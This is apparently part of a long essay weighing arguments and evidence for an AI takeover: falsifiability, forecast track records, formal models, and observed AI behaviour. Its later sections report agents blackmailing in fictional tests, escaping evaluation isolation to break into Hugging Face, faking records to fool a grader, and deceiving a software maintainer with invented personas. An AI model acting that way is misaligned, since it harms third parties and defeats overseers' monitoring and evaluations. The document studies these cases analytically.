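The weak version of instrumental convergence, that power would help with most goals, is well supported, and Tarsney proves a precise form of it for idealised agents. The takeover argument needs a claim between this and Thorstad's strong version. At least one system able to take over must want something enough to prefer a takeover to its alternatives, despite the risks and anything training has taught it about leaving people in charge. No theorem establishes this, because it depends on what training does to real systems. An estimate like Carlsmith's original 5 percent requires only that such a system be a realistic possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares need the claim to be true of nearly every superintelligence that companies could build with present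 methods, and neither the analogy with evolution nor the number of possible goals can support that much confidence.

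## Must the case make testable predictions or rest on a formal model?

No theorem settles what training does to an AI system's goals. Critics therefore ask doomers to predict something people can check before a catastrophe, or to publish a formal model whose assumptions others can examine. Both requests are reasonable, but what we can conclude when a doomer fails to meet them depends on how confident that doomer is.

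### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of training whose predictions have held up on existing systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", because nobody could find out it was wrong in time for the answer to be useful.

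They say the book offers no such theory. Its main chapter on misalignment has a conversation between two aliens watching Earth and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI but, by their account, almost no experiments. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and then said their theory had always been compatible with this.

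Barnett and colleagues also think that if the theory were true, people would by now have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone. This is their weakest point, because today's systems are not capable enough to carry out such a plot, and a more capable one might wait until it had the access it needed. The lack of visible plots is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

But Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss all good behaviour as a product of training. They say we can learn little from a chatbot's friendliness because companies trained it to seem friendly, yet their online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour, from blackmail to flattery, as what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour is more likely when the theory is true, good behaviour is less likely, so it counts against the theory at least a little.

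Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem when they reply that all six kinds of behaviour are human rather than alien, so the evidence supports the opposite theory. If they are right, the theory has been tested and the evidence counts against it, so it is testable. They could answer that the theory is testable as the book states it, and becomes untestable only when Yudkowsky and Soares defend it.

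### Is the end easier to predict than the path?

Doomers often reply that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays a strong chess program will lose, though nobody can say which moves will beat him. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but its chance of lasting an hour is $2^{-60}$, less than one in a quintillion.

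The reply is sound for chess and atoms because people have a long record of both. Programs have beaten many players, and physicists have timed the decay of huge numbers of atoms. Nobody has any such record for superintelligences. The chess comparison also assumes that people and AI systems would be opponents in a game that only one side can win, which sceptics dispute.

A theory that predicts an outcome usually also implies something about the events leading up to it. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit Earth in 2040 can also say where to point a telescope next Tuesday. She may not know the asteroid's colour, but it would be unfair to fault her for that. Similarly, doomers don't have to predict next year's products, but they should be able to say what their theory implies about the next few years.

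The case does seem to imply testable predictions. If training produces goals that match the developers' wishes only in familiar situations, new failures should keep appearing as companies give more capable systems new kinds of work. If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers get what they train for, failures should become rarer, and the ones that developers fix should stay fixed. Each side could write down how many serious failures it expects by a certain date.

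### Hard to check does not mean false

If someone tosses a coin into the sea, nobody will ever know which side it landed on, but the chance that it landed heads is still a half. "It landed tails" is just as hard to check as "it landed heads", so the difficulty of checking isn't a reason to believe either. We should be suspicious only if someone says he is 99 percent sure which side it landed on. Likewise, nobody can now test the claim that AI systems will take over or the claim that they never will, so the lack of a test isn't a reason to believe either one.

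The prediction that AI will take over some day can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline, whereas a takeover would disprove the prediction that AI will never take over. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim that would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive and in charge decades later. But running this test would kill everyone if they are right.

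### Rivals who expect the same things

A successful prediction favours a theory only over rivals that predicted something else. Suppose two engineers are watching a reservoir fill. One thinks the dam will burst when the water reaches 30 metres, and the other thinks it will hold. Both expect the water to reach 20 metres by March. When it does, the result doesn't favour either engineer's view over the other's, though it favours both over the view of a colleague who said the reservoir would stay dry.

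Recent AI progress supports doomers who expected AI systems to become very capable over people who thought this was centuries away. It doesn't support them over Barnett and colleagues, whose company is trying to automate jobs with AI. Useful and mostly obedient chatbots aren't much evidence for Barnett and colleagues either, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a system with strange goals would also be helpful in ordinary situations. The two sides' forecasts about superintelligence are largely untested against each other, so neither side can win the argument by calling the other's forecast unfalsifiable.

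Very high confidence still needs a source. Suppose a woman was 80 percent sure in 2020 that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and what she has seen since has made her 95 percent sure. Her odds have gone from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, so she must think that what she saw was 4.75 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. It might have been 95 percent likely if she is right and 20 percent likely if she is wrong. The opposite observation would then have been 5 percent likely if she is right and 80 percent likely if she is wrong. If she had seen that instead, her odds should have become

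$$4 \times \frac{0.05}{0.80} = 0.25,$$

which is a credence of 20 percent. She should be able to say what this opposite observation was, and ideally she would have said so in 2020. If nothing she might have seen would have made her less confident, then nothing she did see can have made her more confident.

She might reply that her confidence comes from argument rather than observation, just as people are nearly certain that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine without inspecting each new design. But they rely on physical laws that have survived a great deal of testing, and the takeover argument doesn't rest on any such laws. The demand for predictions is therefore a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, and also for a sceptic who is 99.9 percent sure that people would keep control of a superintelligence. It is much less of a problem for someone who gives a takeover a 5 percent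 chance because she doesn't know what training will produce.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Some people who fear a takeover have made detailed predictions, mostly about how capable AI systems will become. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI systems start doing all the coding at a leading AI company in 2027, speed up its research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

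The group later graded its own forecasts for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
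| Leading company's lead over its competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group concluded that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The score depends on the grading method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged across categories to keep those seven from dominating. The median of the individual predictions was 84 percent of the forecast pace. On METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, progress was at 104 percent of the pace in one version of the group's model, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph it had shown the public, which contained an error. A more critical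 grader might have chosen differently. But the group made predictions that could turn out wrong, said which ones had, and moved its expected dates later.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, before OpenAI hired him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls that forecast "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as a history of the four years that followed. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.

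A much clearer test is due at the end of 2026. On the AI 2027 model's central path, AI systems will by then complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80 percent reliability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the typical expert expected 3.4 hours. The first forecast is about 35 times the second, counting a working week as 40 hours. The result will be hard to measure because METR's tasks are too short to test very capable systems reliably.

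### The experts who were too cautious

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of forecasting) about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

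The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend.

Experts surveyed later, in November and December 2025, were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the typical expert expected the best system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, and that earlier systems had together already solved three, so the jump was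 smaller than it looked.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to another survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### What a good forecast of capability shows

If someone has forecast AI capability well in the past, that is a reason to trust their next capability forecast, which is one premise of the takeover argument. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about what goals training will produce or whether people will notice mistakes in time.

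The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people in its tournament had been on the short-term questions with how likely they thought various existential catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The 38 questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between skill at forecasting AI and good judgement about a takeover. But neither doomers nor sceptics can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them.

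Still, the sceptics' mistakes matter if their scepticism depends on slow progress. A sceptic who thinks a takeover is very improbable because capable AI is a long way off should raise her estimate after progress has been faster than she expected several times. If she expects capable AI soon but trusts people to control it, the same surprises give her little reason to change her mind.

Predictions about capability are also much easier to grade than predictions about alignment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the prediction "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The commenter hopes that research into the inner workings of neural networks will eventually measure alignment as clearly as test scores do capability. Until then, most of the forecasts people can check will be about capability, the part of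 the argument on which Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree least.

### Cowen's request for a model

Tyler Cowen, who thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, wants a model as well as predictions. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks on the EconTalk podcast, where he says that people who feared Covid or climate change had models. Others could judge the assumptions and test the results against data. He could find no such model of how AI would end the world, despite about 20 years of discussion.

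Cowen also asked for a refereed paper, in a leading science journal, with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. *Where's the foom?* ("foom" is slang for an AI system's sudden self-improvement) lists three papers that people offered him, none of which meets his request. Carlsmith's report multiplies probabilities, but they come from his own judgement. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that present methods could produce systems that seek power, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sets out research problems.

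One person responded to the podcast by building a small model. In the model, AI systems become better aligned for a while, then quickly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The builder says Cowen thought the model was cool but not evidence, and the builder agrees.

Suppose that in a formal model, people's skill at oversight starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year, while AI systems' skill at deception starts at 2 and rises by 2 a year. Deception overtakes oversight after eight years. If deception rises by only half a point a year, it never does. The model's result just restates its assumption about which skill grows faster, and that is what people need to find out.

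Even a model that uses real data can fail because of one bad number. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when AI would become powerful. Her estimates of spending and computing prices were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year, largely on the basis of one paper about a fairly easy task. The true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243.

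Economists have since built formal models of related questions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* calculates how much a country should spend on making AI safer. In most of its simulations, the country should spend at least 1 percent of national income every year for a decade, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

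Anyone who says there are no models is therefore out of date. But a calculation of how much to spend takes the level of risk as an input, so it can't justify that level, and a model of a race can't be used to predict what goals training will produce. Tarsney's theorems about power are also formal, but they leave out training. Models like these are useful for finding which assumption makes the most difference and for checking whether people's conclusions follow from their premises.

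The lack of a paper in a leading journal is also weaker evidence against the case than Cowen suggests. The economist Growiec, who is himself worried about superintelligence, says that reviewers hate unfamiliar assumptions and that editors prefer to play it safe. If he is right, even a sound paper on AI risk might struggle to get published. But people who can't get published often make this complaint, including those whose work is bad.

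### How physicists checked for the end of the world

Physicists have twice taken seriously the possibility that their work would destroy the world. During the Second World War, scientists working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. For that to happen, nitrogen in the air would have to release energy by nuclear fusion faster than the hot air lost it. The scientists calculated both rates and found that the air would always lose energy faster.

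Decades later, some people feared that particle colliders would create tiny black holes or a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered mainly that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years with more energy than any collider produces. The Moon's survival is useful evidence because people might still have been around to notice if cosmic rays had destroyed it.

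Neither method transfers easily to AI. The bomb's designers knew which quantities to compare, but nobody knows the equivalent quantities for a superintelligence, and no comparable natural process has been going on for billions of years. Some commenters on *Where's the foom?* conclude that a calculation is impossible without a general science of intelligence. The post's author replies that Los Alamos didn't need a model of everything the bomb would do to society, only of the one step that mattered. This is a good reply, and researchers could likewise model a single premise, such as whether AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding it up.

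Good physicists can also leave something out. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert. It wasn't, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

The comparison also puts a burden of proof on AI companies. The physicists asked whether they could show that the danger was negligible, rather than asking worried people to prove that the atmosphere would ignite. Cowen asks doomers for a model in which the risk is high, but nobody has published a comparable calculation in which the risk of building a superintelligence is negligible. If we reject every claim that lacks a formal model, we also have to reject the claim that the risk is negligible.

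### Should AI 2027 have gone to a journal?

AI 2027 came with a computer model of when AI systems would outperform human coders. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of his targets was a curve to which the forecasters had given about a 40 percent probability. In it, the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, and infinitely many take

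$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months}.$$

Under the forecasters' model, AI systems would therefore be able to do tasks of any length within five years, even if today they could only do tasks lasting a few billionths of a second. Titotal also found that the forecasters had shown the public a different curve from the one in their model, and that another simple curve fitted the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

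In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Cowen says the episode vindicates his view that talk of AI doom needs traditional peer review and formal modelling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, saying that titotal's critique was itself peer review, so the system worked. He accepts that the forecasters should have been less certain about the 10 percent, but says they never meant anyone to run the model from billionths of a second.

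Mowshowitz is right that public criticism was quick and thorough. It came within about three months, and titotal says the forecasters were open to it. But titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 until a video about it got millions of views. Public criticism of this kind depends on a forecast becoming famous, and by then many people have seen the mistakes and will never read the corrections. A referee could have caught the mistakes before publication. The forecasters could have had both peer review and public criticism, since people can still criticise a paper after a journal accepts it.

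Cowen's title is misleading, though. The errors were in a forecast of when AI systems would become superhuman coders. Correcting them can change when we expect the danger, but gives us very little evidence about whether those systems would try to take over.

### Observations that should change someone's mind

An observation is more convincing if people agree beforehand on what it would show. That isn't always easy. METR (2025) says that even experts who look at the same measurements of AI systems' ability to do AI research disagree about how much they would speed it up. These observations would nevertheless be hard for one side or the other to explain away:

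- AI systems will become capable enough to take over. Confidence should rise if they begin to manage long projects in the real world, with opponents and unexpected setbacks, and fall if their progress stalls for several years despite heavy spending.
- AI systems will make AI research much faster. Confidence should rise if controlled trials show whole research projects speeding up with each new model, and fall if AI systems write nearly all the code but better models arrive no sooner.
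- Training will produce goals that developers didn't choose. Confidence should rise if faults that developers thought they had removed return in unfamiliar situations, and fall if developers can accurately predict how a system will behave in situations unlike its training.
- Systems with such goals will seek power. Confidence should rise if capable systems take money or computing power that nobody offered them when they have no sign of being watched. It should fall if researchers deliberately train systems to have a bad goal and those systems still leave such opportunities alone.
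- People won't correct the problem in time. Confidence should rise if new abilities appear so suddenly that tests on one model are a poor guide to the next, or if companies keep repeating the same serious failure. It should fall if their fixes keep working on more capable systems.

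## What does the behaviour of AI systems so far show?

In 2023, the arguments for fearing an AI takeover were much stronger than the evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Hadshar looked for three kinds of behaviour and found strong evidence of only one.

In specification gaming, an AI system does what its makers literally asked for instead of what they meant. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. Systems in real use have gone wrong in a similar way. One health-care program used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients cost less because they had less access to care, so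 the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained one program in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner. Hadshar pointed out that such demonstrations were rather crude, and that nobody could look inside the program to see whether it had learned a goal at all.

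She found good theoretical arguments that AI systems might seek power, such as instrumental convergence, but no convincing real-world example. Language models had said they would like to gain resources or avoid shutdown, but they may just have been repeating the sort of thing people write about AI.

Hadshar thought the systems of 2023 might not yet be capable enough, or pursue goals consistently enough, to seek power. AI systems have since become far more capable, so if this explanation is right, examples of power-seeking should have started to appear.

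### Blackmail in an invented office

The first striking examples came from tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. It had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In a more extreme scenario, several companies' models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced.

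These people were fictional, so nobody was harmed. Anthropic had also designed the office so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. Its tests show that ordinary training had not ruled out blackmail, but they don't show how often a model would try it in a real office.

The scenario also reads like the plot of a thriller, so a model trained on a lot of fiction may have just continued the story. Hadshar had the same worry about models that said they wanted power. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model that acts out a thriller with access to real email accounts could ruin an engineer's life.

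Yudkowsky and Soares include both results in their six lines of evidence that AI systems have strange motives. Barnett and colleagues list the other four, which come from ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots encouraged some users' delusions. Some of these did serious harm, but none was an attempt to gain power.

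### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of Hadshar's explanation, because the victim was real and nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents.

It began as an evaluation inside OpenAI, which gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden code to prove it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the problems can't be solved in the intended way.

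OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Agents stuck on impossible problems found a way to leave messages for one another, and within a week about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They also found ways to access the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Several safeguards were off. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI's system for monitoring what its models write as they reason wasn't running on this evaluation either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version of this system would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the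 break-in.

Agents write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read why they joined, to the extent that this text is reliable. The agents had found a trick that gave them the hidden code for any problem. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would check how they got the code and fail them for cheating. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check, so the agents could have handed in their codes and passed without breaking into another company.

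Before METR's investigation, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have regarded this as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents often knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Some of the others still observed limits, though odd ones. Two agents had access to computers that the group had already hacked, yet when one asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request some data, the other objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the first dropped the idea. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did.

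### Was the break-in power-seeking?

Hadshar used Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking as active efforts by a system to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. The break-in fits this definition on a small scale. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in passwords or computers that would be useful for many purposes. OpenAI says some stopped working on their own problems and collected these resources for the group. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behaviour, and Hadshar could find no convincing real-world case of it three years earlier.

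Other details fit a takeover story less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and sometimes ended their runs, so that others could learn about the scoring. They were not pursuing their own survival. This is not entirely comforting, because a group of agents, like an army, is more dangerous if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves.

The agents also faked records of their own actions, and METR found successful fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The fakes it could see were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scoring program. The agents gave some malicious files innocent descriptions to get them past Hugging Face, but they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and people are the ones from whom an AI system would most need to hide a takeover plan.

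METR's investigators are less sure of this finding than they would like to be. The three of them had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account. If it did, it might in particular have understated the number of attempts to deceive people.

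OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Increasingly elaborate cheating had appeared during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had then reinforced it. OpenAI also thinks that the secret messages grew out of training agents to work in teams. If this is right, the break-in has the same kind of cause as the boat that went in circles, because both systems pursued a score that their makers had meant as a measure of something else. The agents could do more harm than the boat, which could only set itself on fire.

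### A hacking exercise that reached real people

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in one of its own tests. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to find out how much the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

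| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

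The rate of one in five runs for Mythos 5 is less striking than it sounds, because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to think the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules. These errors don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

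AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real. If it took everything around it for a game, its lies may have been more like bluffs in poker, and the case would be weaker evidence that it would deceive people it knows to be real. But an agent that can't tell a game from the world is also dangerous, especially since its developers can't rely on it to behave better when the stakes are real.

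No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* adds that AISI had recently found that every leading model it tested for cheating had cheated. Cheating therefore seems very common, while campaigns against real people are rare even with the filters off.

### How do AI systems behave in ordinary use?

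Most of the time, AI systems do roughly what people ask. Barnett and colleagues point out that the alarming behaviour is rare, even though millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never came up in training and often with new tools. AISI says there is no clear sign that anything like its incident has happened outside tests.

This is good evidence that today's products are fairly safe to use. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, hardly ever give a system the chance to gain much power. They therefore show little about what the system would do if it had, for example, the passwords to a data centre.

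Safeguards also account for part of the good behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If, hypothetically, agents did this on 20 percent of tasks without the safeguards and 0.2 percent with them, a company that ran 50,000 tasks would see about 100 attempts instead of 10,000. But 100 could still be too many if the first agent to succeed tells the others how. The safeguards also work only where a company applies them, and in July OpenAI had left them off inside its own research systems.

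OpenAI has since shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This result is hard to weigh without knowing how often the model overstepped and which safeguards were on. It suggests that the problem has outlasted OpenAI's first attempts to fix it, but also that a company can find such a problem in testing and shelve a launch because of it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

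Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. The company was assessing its own product, and one reader could take "low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million. The rating is also about a system that already exists, so Hubinger could agree with it and still think there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

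Any such rating depends heavily on how a model behaves in tests, and good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Most drivers slow down for speed cameras, so their speed there is poor evidence of how they drive elsewhere. A developer who wants to rely on good test results therefore has to show that the model couldn't recognise the tests, or that it behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.

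### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute their six examples to "alien drives", strange motives that mostly, but not always, lead to helpful behaviour. Barnett and colleagues prefer a theory of "human drives", noting that Hitler was a real person and that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter one another.

The six examples can't show which theory is right, because both predict them. Language models learn from human writing, so their bad behaviour will tend to resemble human behaviour whatever its cause.

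The Hugging Face agents are just as hard to classify. They wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered one another, went along with the crowd and made excuses. But students who cheat in an exam don't usually break into another school to find out how it will be marked. Nor do they usually risk their own grades to help strangers cheat, as some of the agents did. METR didn't notice any agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. OpenAI's account suggests a more ordinary explanation than either theory: training rewarded high scores and teamwork, and produced agents that pursued both too far. This is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's squirrels, which hoard nuts without understanding winter, than to human greed or malice, though a drive to get high scores is not very mysterious in a system trained on scores.

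Yudkowsky and Soares also point to models' strange behaviour when users give them bizarre text designed to defeat their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues reply that we have no reason to think a superintelligence would normally receive inputs chosen to confuse it. The break-in weakens this reply, because the message board exposed the agents to orders from a crowd of strangers even though nobody had designed it to lead them astray. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped on the grounds that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one resumed.

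Barnett and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from their theory. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans should be too. This argument works only if the AI systems resemble decent people. Someone who welcomes more intelligent humans in general could still object to an intelligent blackmailer having a million copies of himself and control of the power grid.

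Human drives are therefore not much protection against a takeover. Many people have seized power, most of them with ordinary motives. The difference between human and other drives matters more for what would happen afterwards. Even a tyrant usually wants subjects, admirers and a family, so he has reasons to keep people alive. A system whose drives had nothing to do with people might have no such reasons. Human motives are also easier to predict, and we have long experience of deterring people and bargaining with them. So someone persuaded by Barnett and colleagues' theory should lower her estimate of extinction by more than her estimate of a takeover.

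### How much should the break-in change anyone's mind?

We can work out how much someone should learn from the break-in if we know what she thought beforehand. The numbers here are invented. In early 2026, a woman considers two claims:

- AI agents often exceed their authority when a task is hard and safeguards are weak. She gives this 50 percent.
- AI agents will one day try to take control of humanity. She gives this 10 percent.

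She thinks the first claim is 95 percent likely if the second is true, because agents that would try to take over would hardly respect smaller limits, and 45 percent likely if the second is false. She also thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face has a 30 percent chance of happening within the year if agents often exceed their authority, and a 1 percent chance if they don't.

The table applies her views to 1,000 imaginary worlds.

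| | Worlds | Worlds with such an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents often exceed their authority, and will try to take control | 95 | 28.5 |
| Agents often exceed their authority, but won't try to take control | 405 | 121.5 |
| Agents don't often exceed their authority, but will try to take control | 5 | 0.05 |
| Agents do neither | 495 | 4.95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 155 |

Then the break-in happens, so she knows that she is in one of the 155 worlds in the right-hand column. Agents often exceed their authority in 150 of them, and will try to take control in about 28.5. Her new credences should be

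$$\frac{150}{155} \approx 0.97 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{28.55}{155} \approx 0.18.$$

The break-in has a likelihood ratio of 30 for the first claim, and it has made her almost certain of that claim. For the second claim the ratio is only about 2, so her credence has risen from 10 percent to 18 percent. That is still a large increase from one event, given how terrible the outcome would be, but she still thinks agents probably won't try to take over.

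More incidents of the same kind would add very little. If she became certain that agents often exceed their authority, she would be in one of the 500 worlds in the first two rows, and agents try to take control in 95 of those. Such incidents could therefore never raise her credence above 19 percent. AISI's incident, though alarming, would hardly change her credence, because it mainly supports a claim she already accepts. Someone who treats every new case of cheating or hacking as another big step towards proving a takeover is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

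This calculation uses only the fact that the agents in the break-in exceeded their authority. Other details might change her estimate further. A doomer could point out that hundreds of agents joined forces within days and collected passwords for general use. If she thinks these details are twice as likely in a world where agents will try to take control as in one where they won't, her 18 percent should rise to about 31. A sceptic could point out that the agents were preoccupied with a test score and made little effort to hide from people, and that some of them sacrificed themselves. If she thinks these details are half as likely in a world where agents will try to take control, her 18 percent should fall to about 10, where she started. Both sets of details are true, and people who agree about what happened can still disagree about which set matters more.

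It would help to know what the same agents would have done with a bigger opportunity, or if people had tried to stop them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation at OpenAI. METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI says it has encrypted the model and closed it off even to its own researchers.

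## What should someone who cannot judge the arguments make of expert opinion?

Most people don't have time to work out whether Tarsney's theorems apply to real AI systems, or to read METR's whole report on the Hugging Face break-in, so they rely on people who have done so. This isn't irrational, since most of what anyone knows about medicine or bridges also comes from other people. Someone who fears an AI takeover only because experts have warned of one may have as good a reason as a patient who takes a pill because a doctor prescribed it, depending on what the experts know and how they came to agree.

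### When can you borrow someone else's fear?

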